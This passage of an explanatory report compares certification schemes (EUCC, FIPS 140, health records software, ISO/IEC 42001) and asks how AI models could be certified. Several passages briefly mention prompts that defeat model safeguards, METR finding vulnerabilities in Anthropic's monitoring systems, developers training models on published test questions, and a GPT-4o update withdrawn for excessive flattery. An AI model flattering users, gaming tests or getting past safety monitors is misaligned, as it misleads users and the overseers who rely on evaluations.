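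EUCC requires every product sold under a certificate to be strictly identical to the one certified. A manufacturer that wants to keep a changed product certified sends the certifier an analysis of how each change affects security. For a minor change, the certifier issues a new certificate that expires no later than the old one. For a major change, the laboratory evaluates the product again but can reuse earlier results that still apply. Certificates normally last up to five years. A holder can ask for a reassessment of an unchanged product if new kinds of attack have appeared.

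A manufacturer can also have its patching procedure certified in advance. In the regulation as first adopted, there are three routes:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part of the product, the manufacturer reports it to the certifier within five working days and the certificate stays as it is.
- If the patch makes a minor change that the certified procedure already provides for, the manufacturer sends it to the laboratory within five working days, and the certifier updates the certificate as needed.
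- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security, the manufacturer can release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

### Cryptographic modules in the United States and Canada

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated to FIPS 140, a NIST standard. A module is the hardware or software that performs the encryption. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the validation programme. NIST's own laboratory accreditation programme accredits commercial laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025, and these laboratories test the modules and submit reports. Government reviewers then decide whether to validate each module, so the programme separates the tester from the decision-maker without using a private certifier.

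Around twenty laboratories take part in the programme, which had issued roughly 5,000 certificates by 2025, thirty years after it began. In the early 2020s, vendors often waited more than a year for the government review after the laboratory had finished. To reduce the backlog, in 2024 the programme began to issue interim validations, which follow a shorter review and last two years instead of the usual five. NIST has acknowledged that testing and validation often take longer than product cycles allow, and has a project to automate parts of the work.

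A validation covers only specific versions of a module. Under the rules for FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard, a vendor could get a partial retest if a change affected less than 30% of the module's security-relevant features. A larger change required a full validation. Vendors can use a quicker route for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities, but an agency may still have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a repaired version awaiting approval.

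### Health records software in the United States

The US health department's certification programme for health records software is closest to the ordinary ISO/IEC 17065 model. Testing laboratories hold accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 and certifiers to ISO/IEC 17065, and the department must also authorise both. The certifier decides whether to certify a product, using criteria the department sets by regulation. One company can be both laboratory and certifier, as Drummond Group and SLI Compliance have been. The programme reached most of its market because federal payment rules rewarded the use of certified software. By 2021, about 96% of general hospitals outside the federal system had adopted certified software.

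Under the programme, a new version of a product can inherit the old version's certified status without repeating every test. Developers report updates that affect certified functions, and certifiers collect these reports at least quarterly. From 2022 developers also had to test their software each year in the places where customers used it, and publish the results. Certifiers investigate complaints, but in 2020 the department made random checks on certified products optional.

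A rule finalised in December 2023 extended the programme to predictive AI. Software that supplied a predictive tool had to show users information such as the tool's intended use and how its developer had tested it for validity and fairness. The certifier checked that the software could display this information, but did not decide whether the tool's predictions were accurate enough to use on patients.

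| | EUCC | FIPS 140 | US health records software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Who decides | Certifier accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Certifier accredited to ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Who sets the requirements | Often the applicant, within the Common Criteria framework | NIST | The health department |
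| After a significant change | Re-evaluation that reuses valid results | Partial or full retest | Report to the certifier, with possible inherited status |
| Scale | 112 certificates by October 2026 | About 5,000 certificates by 2025 | About 96% of general hospitals in 2021 |

### What would a certified AI model be?

A certificate for the model file would give a customer little information about the service they use, which also depends on the instructions, tools and safety filters. The file is the obvious thing to certify because it doesn't change unless the developer trains the model further.

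A certifier could instead cover the whole configured service. That certificate would be more useful to the customer but would go out of date sooner. A developer may adjust its standing instructions or filters many times between model releases, and under a rule as strict as EUCC's it would have to at least report each adjustment. The certifier would also need a way to confirm that the developer was still running the certified configuration on its servers.

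The customer often makes changes too. A bank might connect a certified model to its payment system and add two pages of instructions. EUCC handles a similar situation through composite certification. A smart card maker builds on a chip that is already certified, and the laboratory that evaluated the chip shares what it knows with the laboratory evaluating the card. Similarly, a developer could have a model certified for stated conditions of use, and the bank could have the combination certified.

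This would probably save less work for AI than it does for smart cards. A chip's documentation specifies which protections the card maker should rely on and how to use them. No developer can yet describe as reliably what a language model will do with unfamiliar tools, so the bank's evaluator would have to repeat much of the testing.

The rule that a laboratory can reuse results "that still apply" works only if someone can tell which ones do, and this is hard after a model is retrained. An engineer who changes the display code of a payment terminal can often show that the encryption code is untouched. But further training alters numbers throughout a model, and training that improves its programming might also make it better at hacking or more likely to help with it. A cautious certifier would therefore treat every newly trained model as a major change.

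Filters that run separately from the model are easier to handle. Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that defeats its safeguards and writes a filter to block it. The certifier could apply a rule like EUCC's for critical vulnerabilities and let the developer release the filter immediately, with the laboratory testing it afterwards. Otherwise certification would delay fixes that make the service safer.

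Under EUCC, the European Commission requires the certificate holder to keep a specimen of the product, and the information it gave the certifier, for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. This duty would be valuable for AI even without the rest of the scheme. If developers archived a model with its instructions, tools and settings, investigators could repeat a test after an accident. Without such an archive, developers who retire old models might have no working copy of the service as it was.

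### Who would set the pass mark?

A certifier needs each criterion to specify what the evaluator should measure, under which conditions, and which result is good enough. A requirement such as "the model must be safe" is too vague to use. The invented limit used earlier, that a model may complete at most 25% of a certain kind of hacking task, has the right form. But somebody would have to justify choosing 25% over 10% or 40%, and show that success on those tasks is related to harm.

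Under EUCC, the applicant can write much of the specification itself, in a document called the security target. This describes the product's security functions and the threats it should withstand. The certifier checks that the chosen level of assurance suits the product's intended use. ENISA confirms that the target need not follow any published profile for that category of product. Two products can therefore have been certified against quite different claims, and a buyer has to read each security target to learn what those claims were.

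If AI certification worked this way, a developer could get a certificate for resisting a short list of easy attacks. A published protection profile would reduce this problem by setting common requirements for a whole product category. Under EUCC, either a public body certifies each profile, or a private certifier does so after a national authority has approved the profile. A profile for AI customer-service agents, for example, could name the attacks that every certified agent must withstand.

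Common Criteria also provides a way to specify how strong a defence must be. In version 3.1 of the general evaluation method, the laboratory scores each successful attack by the time it takes, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the product, and the access and equipment required. An attack would score 10 points if an expert (6) needed three weeks (4) to get past a model's safeguards using public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer (0 each).

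The easiest successful attack determines the result. The table shows the lowest score it can have at each level of vulnerability analysis.

| Vulnerability analysis level | EUCC assurance level | Easiest attack must score at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Substantial | 10 |
| 3 | High | 14 |
| 4 | High | 20 |
| 5 | High | 25 |

A model whose easiest known attack scored 10 could therefore pass this part of an evaluation at "substantial" but not at "high". An AI scheme could also rate attacks by difficulty, but it would need different point values, because once an expert has published a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, anyone can paste it into a chat window in a few seconds. The score would have to reflect the effort needed to repeat an attack as well as to find it. Attackers can also use AI to search for such prompts, so a score based on human working time could soon be out of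 date.

Fairness is even harder to turn into a pass mark, because people disagree about what to measure. For *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, Freiberger and Buchmann (2024) interviewed 14 specialists, 12 of them from industry. Some described fairness as equal rates of outcomes for comparable groups. Others described it as getting the same result when only a person's gender or ethnicity changes, and others emphasised inclusiveness. Freiberger and Buchmann grouped the answers under six main criteria with 18 subdivisions. This gives an auditor a good list of topics, but no way to choose between definitions that conflict.

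Writing requirements can take years even where experts largely agree. ENISA developed its first candidate for the EUCC scheme in 2020 and could reuse much of an earlier European agreement, yet certifiers could not issue certificates until February 2025. ENISA reports that its cloud security scheme made no progress in 2025. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026) set out a replacement for the law under which EUCC was created, so EUCC's legal basis may change.

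### Certification when models change every two months

Leading developers average about two months between model releases. If certification takes 12 to 24 months, a developer will release another 6 to 12 models before the first one is certified. Even a four-month evaluation spans two releases, and that excludes the certifier's review. Certifying each leading model separately and in full on the EUCC timetable would therefore be of little use to anyone who wants the newest one.

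Starting earlier would help a little. A certifier with access to models before release could prepare while the developer was still training, and most of the paperwork on safeguards would carry over from one model to the next. Automated tests can run in days, but expert attacks on a model's safeguards take weeks, as METR's three-week exercises did, and a reviewer then needs time to read the results and ask questions. A certificate within two months seems possible for a narrow set of automated tests, but it would leave out much of what people worry about.

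The developer could also wait for certification before releasing the model. Governments make drug companies wait for approval, and they could impose the same rule on AI models that might cause serious harm. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that held back its model for a year would lose customers to competitors that released theirs sooner. Waiting times like those of EUCC or FIPS 140 are therefore realistic for frontier models only if the law makes every competitor wait.

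Some customers don't need the newest model. A hospital that has spent a year fitting an AI tool into its work may prefer a certified version that stays the same for three years. For such customers, a developer could freeze one model from time to time, pay for a full evaluation and promise to limit later fixes to its safeguards. Open-weight models would suit this arrangement particularly well, because the customer can keep the certified file and no supplier can quietly replace it.

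A certifier could also certify the release process instead of each model. It would check that every new model went through the same tests before release, and would retest some of the models itself. Certification could then keep up with developers, since a new model would not need a new certificate. But a bad model can still pass through a good process, particularly if the tests miss a new kind of danger.

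### Is the certificate worth having?

The best reason to certify AI models is that someone outside the company would have to decide whether they meet a requirement. An evaluator can report a 22% success rate on hacking tasks without saying whether that is alarming, but a certifier has to compare the figure with the requirement and take responsibility for the conclusion. A school or small business that couldn't interpret the test report could still look up the certificate.

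The continuing duties matter as much. After delivering a report, an evaluator may have no further access to the model and no obligation to look at it again. In a scheme with surveillance, the certifier must return, and the developer must keep records of complaints and show them on request. Under EUCC, a holder whose certificate is suspended is also expected to tell purchasers of the affected products. Few users of AI models now have a comparable promise that someone will warn them if an earlier safety finding no longer holds.

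The main objection is that a certifier needs agreed requirements before it can begin, and AI has none for most of the serious risks. A scheme started too early would probably certify what is easy to measure. The certificate might then cover only accuracy and resistance to older attacks, while customers took it to mean that the model was safe.

In May 2017 the US Justice Department announced that eClinicalWorks, a health records software company, would pay $155 million to settle allegations that included cheating on certification. The department alleged that the company had typed in the 16 drug codes that the test required instead of building software that could look up any drug code. A developer could similarly train a model on a certifier's published test questions. Secret questions, like those in NIST's evaluation programme, would make this harder.

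Certification could also discourage improvements. If a company would lose its certificate by changing a product, it has a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed or to describe a large change as a small one. The risk is greatest where buyers must choose certified products, as federal agencies must under FIPS 140. A fast route for approving safety fixes reduces this risk, but the certifier then has to trust the company's description of the fix until a laboratory can check it.

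These objections apply most strongly to a general certificate for a frontier model, and less to a narrow one stating, for example, that a named customer-service agent does not reveal other customers' account details under a published set of attacks. A buyer can understand that claim, a laboratory can test it repeatedly, and a certifier can withdraw the certificate if someone finds a simple attack that works.

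### Existing certificates for AI products

Some organisations already offer certificates of this kind, which differ in what they cover and how they are overseen. The CertifAIEd programme of IEEE, the engineering association, assesses AI systems for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, using assessors that IEEE itself authorises. In France, the national testing laboratory LNE introduced a certification in 2021 for the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. Because it covers a process, it is closer to type 6 than to an assessment of one model.

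A newer scheme, AIUC-1, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up founded to insure AI agents. It combines a yearly audit with technical tests at least every quarter, which is much closer to the pace of AI releases than a five-year certificate. The company describes the audit firms it approves, the first of which was Schellman, as accredited, but their approval comes from the scheme's owner and not from an accreditation body such as ANAB.

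In many markets, certifiers can operate legally without accreditation. An unaccredited certificate may still rest on careful work, but no outside body has checked that the certifier keeps its evaluators separate from its decision-makers or withdraws certificates when it should. A buyer who wants that assurance should check that the certifier's scope of accreditation lists both ISO/IEC 17065 and the AI scheme by name.

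## What governs auditors of ISO/IEC 42001, and what does their certificate guarantee?

Certifiers of AI management systems need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1, with the additions that ISO/IEC 42006 made in July 2025. Their certificate guarantees that an outside auditor examined how an organisation governs its AI and found that it met ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not guarantee how any particular model behaves.

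ISO (2015) is still the current edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, although a periodic review that closed in March 2026 may lead to a revision. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body for certifiers, covers both standards clause by clause.

### What the auditors examine

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

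| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The policy, and the executive who approved it |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | The risk register |
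| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Training records |
| 8. Operation | Apply the controls and repeat the assessments when needed | The approval records for one model release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and report to top management | Minutes of the management review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | The log of corrective actions |

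Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risk. They cover topics such as the life cycle of an AI system, the data used to develop it, the information given to users, and relations with suppliers. Under one control, for example, the organisation documents how it will verify and validate an AI system and which criteria it will apply, but it chooses those criteria itself.

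The annex works as a checklist. An organisation decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares them with the annex to see whether it has missed anything. It can add controls of its own, or leave out some of those in the annex if it gives a reason. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* accordingly says the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

The organisation records these choices in its statement of applicability. According to *ISO 42001 Audit*, a guide by the compliance company CertPro, the statement covers every control in the annex, justifies each decision and is consistent with the organisation's risk treatment plan. A hospital that buys all its AI could probably exclude the controls on training data, but a company that trains its own models would struggle to justify doing so.

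In the impact assessment, the organisation must consider what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, through both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then use the result in its risk assessment. A bank with a credit-scoring model would have to consider the people it wrongly refuses as well as its own losses on bad loans. The standard requires the bank to document the impact assessment, but not to publish it.

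### Calculating the audit time

Before an audit, the certifier calculates how many days it will take. The main input is the number of people whose work falls within the AI management system, with part-time staff and contractors converted into full-time equivalents. The figures below are a selection from *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide by the audit firm Sensiba, which attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006.

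| People in scope | Auditor days for an AI producer | For an AI user | For a client with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose a developer has 80 people who work on AI full time, 60 who spend half their time on it, and contractors equal to 10 full-time posts. Its headcount is 80 + 30 + 10 = 120, so the audit takes 12 days if the developer is only a producer and 16 if it has several roles. The certifier must also consider the client's complexity, sites, outsourcing and risks. It can divide the days among several auditors but can't reduce the total because of it, and it must add time to evaluate how the client corrects any problems.

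Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. A client with several roles and ten people gets 0.65 auditor days per person, while one with 175 people gets 0.1. For comparison, METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took nearly 140 working days, mostly on one question. A leading developer has far more than 175 employees, so its audit would be longer than any in the table, but the auditors would also have to cover its whole management system.

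### The two stages of the audit

In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. They read the client's policies, statement of applicability, risk and impact assessments, and internal audit results. *How Long Does ISO 42001 Take?*, by the compliance software company ISMS.online, puts this stage at one to three auditor days. The certifier then writes a report and checks that the stage 2 team has the right skills. Before stage 2, the client can fix problems the auditors pointed out.

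Before the audit, the certifier also has to ask whether the client will withhold any relevant records, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do the audit without those records, the certifier must tell the client that it can't go ahead until the auditors have access. An external evaluator who can only send questions to a model has no comparable rule.

Stage 2 tests whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. If the policy requires a safety lead to approve every model release, the auditors might pick several releases and ask to see the record of each approval.

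Auditors can only check a sample of a client's records. Suppose a developer changed its models and filters 200 times in a year and skipped the required approval 10 times. An auditor who reads the records of 10 randomly chosen changes has about a 59% chance of missing every skipped approval. The auditor would have to read the records of about 50 changes to reduce that chance to 5%. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the client that they worked from a sample, and to repeat this in their report.

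A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise minor. One missing signature would normally be minor, but months of releases without any approval would be major. Several minor problems with the same requirement can also add up to a major one. The auditors describe the evidence but must not suggest a cause or a solution, because that would be advising the client. The client has to find the cause itself.

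Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must first verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformities, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones, so a newly certified company may still have known problems. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

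### Surveillance, renewal and new models

The certifier must conduct a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits cover only part of the system, but always review internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. In the third year, a renewal audit examines the effectiveness of the whole system. The certifier can also visit at short notice, for instance to investigate a complaint. It must suspend the certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements.

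The client has to report changes that could affect the management system. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not new products. A developer with a new model every two months could therefore release about six models between annual visits, and 18 during the life of one certificate, without triggering an extra audit. Management system certification is thus much easier to keep up to date than product certification, but the auditors may never look at the records of the model a customer is using.

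### The ban on consulting

A certifier under ISO/IEC 17021-1 may not offer management system consultancy to anyone, and neither may any organisation it controls. It also may not carry out internal audits for clients it certifies. If a related company has advised a client, the usual safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client.

ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban by forbidding certifiers to advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not get around the rule on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments (ISO, 2025). Auditors can still teach public courses and point out opportunities for improvement, as long as they do not recommend specific solutions.

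The ban prevents certifiers from auditing their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds on competence

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lets each certifier define much of the competence its auditors need. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum requirements for AI. Each auditor must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
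- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- supervised experience from at least ten audit days or three management system audits within the past five years

A team leader needs more experience, including supervised audits under someone who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done that when the standard came out, so until 2027 three information security audits can count instead. The team as a whole must also understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

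These requirements are reasonable for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but thin for judging the procedures of a leading developer. An auditor with one year of AI experience may confirm that a company tested its model for hacking ability without noticing that the test used weak tools. ISO/IEC 42006 allows technical experts to help but does not require anyone on the team to have run a safety evaluation.

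The standard also forbids certifiers from outsourcing these audits to another organisation, although they can hire individual auditors on contract. It requires insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's revenue, to cover damage caused by a client breaching its organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001. It specifically excludes product liability from this cover.

### Who accredits the certifiers

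Two American accreditation bodies, ANAB and IAS, were early to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB had accredited Schellman by January 2025, when Schellman certified Anthropic, and IAS had accredited Mastermind by March 2025. The Dutch Accreditation Council also accredits certifiers for the standard.

The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* announced a programme starting on 17 February 2025. ISO had not yet published ISO/IEC 42006, so the council assessed applicants against the final draft. Some well-known certificates date from this early period, and their first audits may not have followed the published rules on competence and audit time. Later surveillance and renewal audits can apply those rules.

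The British accreditation body, UKAS, ran a pilot and in September 2025 named seven certifiers close to completing it, including BSI, LRQA, Intertek and Schellman. It had 12 more applications in progress, and its assessors were watching the applicants' auditors at work in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. UKAS then granted its first accreditation to BSI, in January 2026 according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Schellman's participation shows that a certifier may want a second accreditation even though the international arrangement is supposed to make one sufficient.

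Accounting firms are also entering the market. Aprio, an American accounting and advisory firm, gained accreditation in July 2026, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026). These firms have long experience in auditing, but many also sell advice on risk and security, so they have to keep certification separate from that business and refuse to certify some of their own consulting clients.

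### Which AI developers hold certificates

CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Google was one of the first, and Manfra (2024) announced its accredited certificate in December 2024. Anthropic (2025) followed in January, and Microsoft (2025) had a certificate for its workplace assistant by March. The table below also draws on OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, a later Microsoft announcement about its cloud services, and an IBM announcement.

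| Company | What it says the certificate covers | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named on its compliance page |
| IBM | The Granite family of open models | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat, and separately Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind |
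| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as an AI producer and provider | Not named on its security page |

OpenAI's description is the broadest. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists compliance by product but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so it is little help to a customer who wants to confirm the description for one product. Anthropic's help page on its certifications lists the standard in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and covers consumer products in a separate article. A customer would therefore need to read the certificate to learn whether it covers the consumer versions of Claude. Knowing whether a certificate covers models that a developer uses only internally would be just as important for safety, but none of these descriptions makes that clear.

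Companies also tend to describe the certificate as if it certified their products. IBM called Granite the "first open model family to meet that bar", and Google Cloud describes its products as certified. The standard applies to the organisation's management system, whose scope includes those products. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to stop clients from implying that a management system certificate certifies a product, and to act against misleading claims.

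The amount of information disclosed also varies. A certifier must confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and give its scope, but the audit report is normally confidential. Microsoft does more than the rules require for 365 Copilot, offering customers the audit report as well as the certificate.

### What one certificate says

A-LIGN (2025), for example, certified Automation Anywhere, a company that sells software for automating office work, in a decision dated 21 October 2025. The certificate states that the company has a management system according to ISO/IEC 42001. Its scope covers all the company's AI-based automation products, including AI agents, the company's own models and outside models it reaches through services such as Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. The certificate gives the auditing standard as "ISO/IEC 170201-1", apparently a misprint for 17021-1.

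A customer learns from this that A-LIGN looked at how Automation Anywhere manages those products and the outside models in them. The certificate is not evidence that the outside models are safe, since Automation Anywhere did not build them. It contains no test results and no error rate for the AI agents.

Some of the missing information is in the statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of that statement but not to reproduce it. Two companies that excluded different controls can therefore hold almost identically worded certificates, so a careful customer should ask for the statement as well.

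The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the holder to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, so the mark should presumably not appear on a chatbot's start screen either. Some certifiers add their own warnings. EY CertifyPoint's certificate for Google's quality management, issued under the same auditing standard, states that it gives no assurance about the organisation's performance, citing the limits of sampling.

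### How a company can conform while its model fails

An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and still release an unsafe AI system, because the standard requires each organisation to set its own risk criteria. Suppose two developers each test how often attacks get past their chatbot's safeguards. The first allows release only if at most 5% of attacks succeed, and the second allows up to 30%. If 20% of attacks succeed against each chatbot, the first developer must hold its chatbot back, while the second can release its own. Both developers have followed their procedures, and both can be certified.

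ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to check that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for and that the management system is effective. They could raise a nonconformity if the second developer had no reason for choosing 30%, or if its impact assessment ignored an obvious kind of misuse. But they can't require 5%, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such number. It also doesn't require every developer to test for dangers such as hacking or biological weapons.

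The vulnerabilities that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring systems came to light fourteen months after the company announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard requires organisations to monitor their AI systems, but it does not require the monitoring to withstand three weeks of expert attack. The vulnerabilities therefore do not show that Schellman's audit was wrong, but they do show why a customer should not treat the certificate as a substitute for such an attack.

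Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) found in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that testing could expose problems that a document review might miss. They rebuilt the emotion recognition model from an interactive art installation and assessed it with a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Their first assessment found too little data on age and ethnicity to judge fairness. Technical tests then revealed further weaknesses, including inconsistent performance. The example is small, the same people improved and assessed the system, and they did not conduct an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who only read documents could also miss such problems.

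### The case for auditing the process

Defenders of management system certification can reply that many harms begin with process failures that testing the model would not reveal. A developer may test one version and release another, or switch off a filter during an update and forget to restore it. Complaints about dangerous answers may go to an inbox that nobody reads. An evaluator who receives a model for two weeks would not learn of these failures, whereas an auditor can ask for the release records and the complaints log.

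A company can make a bad decision despite good test results. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that its usual tests had looked good, and that it had released the update although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Repeating the tests would not have helped, but an auditor could have asked who had the authority to act on the testers' doubts and what the company's rules required that person to do.

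A process audit can also remain useful after the model it covered is obsolete. If a developer learns to record incidents and correct their causes, its later models may benefit. CEPA quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, as saying that standards gave the company a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy. Synthesia has an interest in the certificate's reputation, however, and older fields have more evidence on whether certified organisations perform better.

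The reply is a good reason to have these audits, but not to accept them in place of tests. A sound process makes it more likely that someone runs the right test and acts on the result. But it can't reveal a danger that neither the company nor its auditors have thought of, and it leaves the company free to accept a risk that outsiders would reject.

### Why the other standards would not suit this audit

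ISO/IEC 17025 has requirements for test items, instrument calibration and measurement uncertainty that do not fit the auditors' work. Proficiency testing would also be difficult, because nobody can give several audit firms identical copies of a working company. The standard also lacks rules that matter for this work, such as minimum audit time, annual surveillance, third-party status and the ban on advising clients.

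ISO/IEC 17065 is a closer fit, since it can cover processes as well as products. But ISO/IEC 42001 is about an entire organisation's policies, responsibilities and ability to correct itself. Certifying an organisation under a product standard would also encourage customers to think the certificate applies to the model rather than the company, a mistake ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to prevent.

An audit of an AI management system can form part of a wider scheme for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO, 2025). The product certifier could accept the existing certificate as evidence about the developer's organisation and spend its own time testing the model.

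## How reliable have accredited laboratories and certifiers been in other fields?

Accreditation seems to prevent some gross mistakes, but it has not stopped laboratories, auditors and certifiers from favouring the clients who choose and pay them. On shared test samples, accredited laboratories are usually about as accurate as unaccredited ones, though they may make fewer extreme errors. Certifiers are harder to study because audits are difficult to repeat. The best experiment on auditors, from the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that they report far more honestly when someone other than the client assigns, pays and checks them.

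### Accredited and unaccredited laboratories on the same samples

Proficiency tests allow a fairly direct comparison of accredited and unaccredited methods, since every participant measures the same material. Thompson, Mathieson and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, used results from FAPAS, a British scheme that asks participants whether the method they used was accredited. They picked 50 combinations of substance and test material at random from the 2006 reports, then set aside the outliers, meaning results far from all the others. The remaining results differed between the two groups by no more than chance could explain, but outliers were about twice as common in the unaccredited group.

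The outliers may matter more to customers than the averages. A homeowner loses little if a laboratory reports 9.4 µg/L of lead instead of 9.5, but could come to harm if someone misplaces a decimal point. ISO/IEC 17025's rules on records, authorised staff and approval of reports plausibly catch some such errors.

Most other comparisons are no more favourable to accreditation. Steel and Turner, two scientists at NIST, reviewed seven papers on the benefits of accreditation in *Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*. Six found little or no benefit, and one found a strong benefit. The six included comparisons of measurements of zinc in blood serum and cadmium in water. Steel and Turner suggest that accreditation mainly shows that a laboratory has an organised system for records, contracts and deadlines, and that people wrongly take it as a sign of accurate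 results.

More recent studies had similar results. Karfopoulos, Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization of NORM*, compared 31 laboratories in 21 countries that measured natural radioactivity in phosphate ore and in a by-product of fertiliser production. Accreditation status did not correlate with accuracy, although 31 laboratories are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A major cause of poor results was that laboratories had not properly tested an assumption about the balance between radioactive elements in the sample. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests* reports good results from both accredited and unaccredited methods in tests for mould toxins in 2019 and 2020, where about three-quarters of the methods were accredited.

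Accreditation may help most when a test is new. *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality* uses 691 observations from 2010 to 2016 of laboratories that test for gene variants in colorectal cancer. Accreditation made no difference to their overall scores. But when laboratories began testing the NRAS gene in 2013 and 2014, the accredited ones made 47% fewer analysis errors. Over 2013 to 2016, the difference was no longer statistically significant, possibly because the unaccredited laboratories had caught up.

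These comparisons probably understate what accreditation does for the worst laboratories, because careless laboratories are less likely to join proficiency tests. The unaccredited laboratories that do join already care about their results, and may work to the same standard as accredited ones or be preparing to apply for accreditation. Participants also usually know which sample is the test, so the results may overstate the quality of their routine work.

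### What fourteen years of audits found in one laboratory

*Meta-audit of laboratory ISO accreditation inspections* (Wilson, Smye and Wallace, 2015) looked at what audits had achieved in one public health laboratory in Northern Ireland. Two scientists from outside the laboratory read the records of 333 audits from 2000 to 2013, most of them internal, and judged whether each recorded problem could have affected a test result or the service to customers.

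| What the audit recorded | Number of audits |
|---|---|
| No breach of the standard | 143 |
| Breaches unlikely to affect results or service | 170 |
| Breaches that might have affected them at some point | 17 |
| An investigation of a problem already known | 2 |
| A breach likely to have affected results | 1 |

In the last case, staff had been using an automatic bacterial colony counter incorrectly. No audit had discovered the error. The laboratory noticed it because five external test samples, spread over ten months, gave results outside the acceptable range.

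Wilson and colleagues conclude that accreditation audits work like a poor medical screening test, with many false alarms and few useful findings. They also estimate that accreditation raised the laboratory's costs by about a third. However, they are strong critics of the system, and their data can be read more favorably. Most of the breaches that could have affected results date from the first two years, when staff were new to accreditation. Supporters of accreditation would hope for roughly this pattern, in which a laboratory fixes its serious problems early and then has few left to find. Nobody can tell which reading is right without comparing the laboratory to a similar one that never sought accreditation.

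### Cannabis laboratories and the 20% threshold

Cannabis laboratories in the United States have a reason to report high levels of THC, the main intoxicating compound, whereas the laboratories in these comparisons had no reason to prefer a particular answer. States that allow cannabis sales require laboratories to measure THC. Growers choose the laboratory, and they get a higher price for flower with more THC.

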